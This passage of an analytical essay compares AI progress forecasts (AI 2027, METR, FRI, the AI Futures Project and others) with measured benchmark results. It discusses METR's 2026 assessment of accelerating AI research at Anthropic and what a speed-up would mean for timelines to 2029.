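| *AI 2027*: progress to the end of 2025 | the scenario's pace | about 65% of that pace | Too fast |
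| FRI's median expert: benchmark progress | slower gains | substantially faster gains | Too slow |
| Claim quoted by Marcus: the messiest tasks of over an hour, by May 2026 | a reasonable job on most | 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks completed in June 2026 | Wrong profile |

Of the two SWE-bench forecasts, the one for the best scaffold was too high and the one for a minimal scaffold was too low. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the best models scored about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best scaffold to add 33 points, but it added about 7. By then, developers had probably trained their models to use tools so well that the scaffold mattered less.

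Flaws in the benchmark may explain the 6-point miss on the higher forecast. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the test, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. An agent that failed all of them despite writing correct code could score at most 84%, below the forecast of 87%. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, so it is unclear how much of the miss was due to bad forecasting. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, still uses the benchmark as the milestone for models released in July 2026, five months after the audit.

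Pimpale and colleagues' interval for when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench runs to May 2033, so no one can show before then that agents took longer than the interval allows.

METR's trend was much too slow. Doubling every seven months from one hour gives 3.3 hours after a year, below the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How *AI 2027* was graded

A self-assessment of *AI 2027* compared the pace of real progress with the pace the scenario had predicted. For example, if the scenario had AI reaching a certain score five months after publication and it took eight, progress on that measure ran at 5/8, or about 63%, of the predicted pace.

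*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates how fast AI progressed relative to the scenario's pace. Combining whole categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected it to happen later still, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

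Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. Revenue exceeded the scenario's prediction, but uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, got a grade of only 17%. One author explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how large uplift was to begin with. According to another comment at the AI Futures Project, their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had believed in early 2025, so uplift had grown, but from a lower starting point than they had thought.

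The scenario was too fast overall and wrong about which developments would come first. It tied commercial success closely to AI's help with research, but customers were willing to pay for AI even though it helped researchers much less than the authors expected.

In November 2026 the same group reversed its verdict on uplift, and it now considers the acceleration of AI research to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That month, Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% time horizon was 111 times the one OpenAI's agents achieved on internal work, and 114 times Google's. Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the scenario therefore depends on the measure. If both claims are right, AI can speed up research a lot without being able to finish long research tasks by itself, which differs from the profile the scenario described.

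### Errors of speed and errors of profile

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on FRI's panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. That evidence comes from benchmarks, where AI has always looked best, so it doesn't show that the experts were wrong about AI's effect on most jobs.

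The claim that Marcus quoted misjudged which kinds of work AI would be able to do. It was based on extending METR's trend line, which covered well-defined software tasks and was itself too cautious. The claim still promised too much because it included messy work. The MIT study suggests that, for self-contained writing tasks, the claim came true well before its deadline. Marcus was right to mock the claim, but he also thought that METR's graph rested on a flawed premise, and anyone who therefore expected slow progress on METR's kind of task was badly wrong.

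Some forecasters have started to distinguish between kinds of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, separates out software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources, and among those, the ones that need no new ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded his expectations, and after he raised them, Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. His update concerns that category and doesn't automatically apply to other software tasks, let alone the rest of research.

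### Is progress speeding up?

Current forecasts differ mainly on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Forecasters who think it is project accelerating progress, while those who think progress is steady extend a straight line. After two or three years, the two projections are far apart.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, examined four measures of progress since 2023. Three of them, including the ECI and METR's horizon, had sped up relative to a single straight line. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted unseen data best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Under this two-line fit, progress sped up once, when reasoning models arrived, and its rate has been steady since.

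The public index still looks steady. Anthropic's internal one does not:

| Index | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best public models | since September 2024 | 14 |
| ECI, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | about 16 |
| OpenAI's own version | since August 2025 | 16.4 |
| Anthropic's own version | up to Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 |
| Anthropic's own version | since October 2025 | about 26 |

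The last figure, 26, is 13.6 multiplied by 1.9, METR's estimate of how many times faster the rate has become. It is approximate, since METR may have used a slightly different starting rate, and the companies' indices use different tests from Epoch AI's, but it is still much higher than 16.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR released its assessment on November 5, 2026, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's data and staff. METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This judgment draws on benchmark scores, which give an estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and on other evidence. According to the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

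METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. The 80% applies to the increase in pace, so if progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI, Anthropic would have sped up to 1.2 times its old rate.

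Anthropic's staff believe the effect on their own work is far larger. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them. The answers are at least compatible with a doubling of the overall pace of work, which by Amdahl's law would result from making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the other 45% unchanged.

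In a METR note published in July, Kwa (2026) started from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, he argued, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the condition may not hold, since agents often write more code than a job needs. Doubling researchers' output also wouldn't double the pace of progress if experiments had to wait for computing power.

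#### What outsiders can check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own. He also said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but readers still have to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

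A larger model may explain part of the jump in benchmark scores. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Anthropic's figures from the spring give his view some support. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 above it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd likewise thought a larger model was one of the most likely explanations at the time, and noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use.

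The estimated speed-up rose from 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. If the jump alone explained the speed-up, the estimate should have shrunk as later models were added, because they would have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. The increase is evidence against Ord's reading, but it is not decisive, since the added models may also have come from larger training runs.

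The estimated speed-up also depends on where the analyst places the breakpoint. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that Anthropic's scores up to Mythos Preview gave a speed-up of either 1.86 or 4.28. METR's estimate is more robust. METR tried different statistical methods, used different sets of benchmarks and left out particular models, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of around two. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result with public data but ended up convinced by it.

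METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for.

#### Why the public trend looks steadier

Anthropic's speed-up is smaller when its new models are compared with rivals' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Catching up would explain how one company can double its pace while the best public score keeps rising by 14 to 16 points a year, because a company that overtakes a rival raises the best score only by the amount its new score exceeds the rival's.

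That explanation can't hold for long, because a company improving by 26 points a year gains 10 to 12 points a year on a field improving by 14 to 16. If METR is right and the pace holds, Anthropic's releases in 2027 should make the public ECI rise faster. If the public ECI is still rising at the same rate at the end of that year, and Anthropic hasn't withheld its best models, the acceleration was probably a temporary catch-up.

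METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. In mathematics it may understate it, because AI's scores there have not started rising much faster even though AI has started to solve famous open problems.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes two years of progress happen in one. In August the company said the speed-up was less than twofold, but in its latest filing for a stock market listing it says it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has reasons to make its progress sound fast, since it is about to sell shares, but it also has reasons to avoid saying it has crossed the threshold, because crossing it commits the company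 to costly security measures.

For now, the evidence seems to best support a real speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times on checkable tasks at Anthropic. OpenAI's index shows little sign of a similar speed-up at OpenAI.

### What a speed-up does by 2029

The table shows how many years of progress, at the pace before October 2025, would fit into 2027 alone and into the three years from 2027 to 2029.

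| Assumed pace | In 2027 | From 2027 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The old rate | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1.4 times the old rate | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Twice the old rate | 2 years | 6 years |
| Twice in 2027, four times in 2028, eight times in 2029 | 2 years | 14 years |

The last two rows are identical in 2027, so even a forecaster who was certain that the pace of progress had doubled that year couldn't tell whether the total by the end of 2029 would be 6 years of progress or 14. Reaching 14 requires the speed-up to keep growing, which would happen only if each generation of AI helped develop the next more than the previous generation had, and if computing power, data and ideas didn't run short.

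METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The 12-month period covers only the first column of the table.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts soon after METR's report, in what it called a "Q3.5" update. Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The project's two milestones are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. All of its forecasters now think the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

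| Source | Milestone | Success level | Date | Growth assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all parts of AI research | Probably 2027 | Acceleration continues |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | AI research speeds itself up further |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | As above | Under 50% in 2027, likely close by the end of 2028 | Acceleration, with wide uncertainty |
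| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | None stated | March 2028 (a target) | None stated |
| FRI's median expert | Artificial general intelligence | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | None stated |
| Naam | Long tasks in real research work | 80% | None | Far slower than benchmark trends |
| Ord | None | None | None | Noticeable slowing from 2027 |

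The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts a lot in one year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company that had reached this milestone would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group said its timelines had hardly changed. In November Eli Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to do much more than write code, from about 2030 to 2027.

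The group names METR's report as the biggest single reason its median moved three years. Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration only about a 4% chance. Forecasts should change when strong evidence arrives, but the report's key evidence is redacted, and a median that moved this far because of one report could move back just as quickly if the next few models are weaker than expected. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress himself, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks they should have updated months earlier.

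Others moved in the same direction. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and says the report substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build it within a year at about one in three. These people read each other's work and were reacting to the same document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

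OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast. By then, the company wants an "automated researcher" that can make further progress on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. OpenAI says it has already met one such goal, the "automated research intern", but it defined the goal and measured the result itself, and the intern still needed a lot of human help. The same could be true of the automated researcher.

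FRI surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by then. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

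Different definitions explain very little of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. Both milestones cover nearly all desk work, but the AI Futures Project's is harder to meet because it requires an AI to dominate top experts, not just beat nine professionals in ten. Yet the project gives it roughly even odds of being met before 2028. The disagreement must be about growth, where the panel's record on benchmarks counts against it, as the record of *AI 2027* at the end of 2025 does against the AI Futures Project.

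The sceptics, including Naam, mostly don't name dates. Ord said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, but still gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

Several of these forecasts are based on the assumption that no one deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for such a slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast for that year will be neither right nor wrong, and the outcome will provide little evidence about its assumptions.

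### What the forecasts imply for the profile

Most of these forecasts attach a date to one milestone, and readers have to work out the profile from its definition.

The AI Futures Project's two milestones imply the most about how the capability profile would change. If a Superhuman AI Researcher probably arrives in 2027, and an AI that can do all white-collar work has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before that year ends, then AI's lead in AI research over law, accounting and management would last months at most. AI would first pull ahead in research and then become more even across all desk work, because the AI researcher would fix the remaining weaknesses. This is the sequence Pueyo describes, on a very short schedule. Neither milestone's definition includes robots.

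It also requires AI's judgment to improve very quickly from its poor performance on METR's evaluation-design task. Mowshowitz reports that the project's discussion centres on research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as the main thing people still contribute. The order projected earlier put choosing research directions after long office jobs and engineering inside a company's own systems. For a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, AI would have to master all three within about a year, or learn research taste before it can reliably do office work.

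METR's report measures well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether that will happen. If checkable work advanced at twice the old rate from 2027 to 2029 while judgment did not speed up, checkable work would gain six years of progress at the old rate and judgment three. Judgment would then end the decade three years further behind than it is today. If both rates doubled, the gap would stay the same. Benchmark scores would be nearly the same in both cases, though workplaces would be very different.

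FRI's definition requires AI to beat most professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the panel's date is when AI overtakes the last of them. An expert could expect AI to overtake programmers in 2027 and still answer 2050 because of judges or diplomats. The medians don't show the order in which AI would overtake occupations, or how many would remain by 2030.

OpenAI's target covers only research and doesn't specify how people and the system would divide the work. A system that runs experiments very well while people choose the questions might meet it, and so might one that needs no people. Naam's figures imply that agents are strong on clean tasks and weak on messy ones, but his evidence comes from AI companies' own staff and has little bearing on other professions.

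Of the forecasts compared here, Greenblatt's comes closest to predicting progress on a single kind of work, because it has a category for software tasks that take little effort to verify and need no new ideas. None of the forecasts gives separate dates for written reports, office software, a company's private systems and household robots. With separate dates, readers could check by 2029 whether a forecaster was right about the order, the pace or both.
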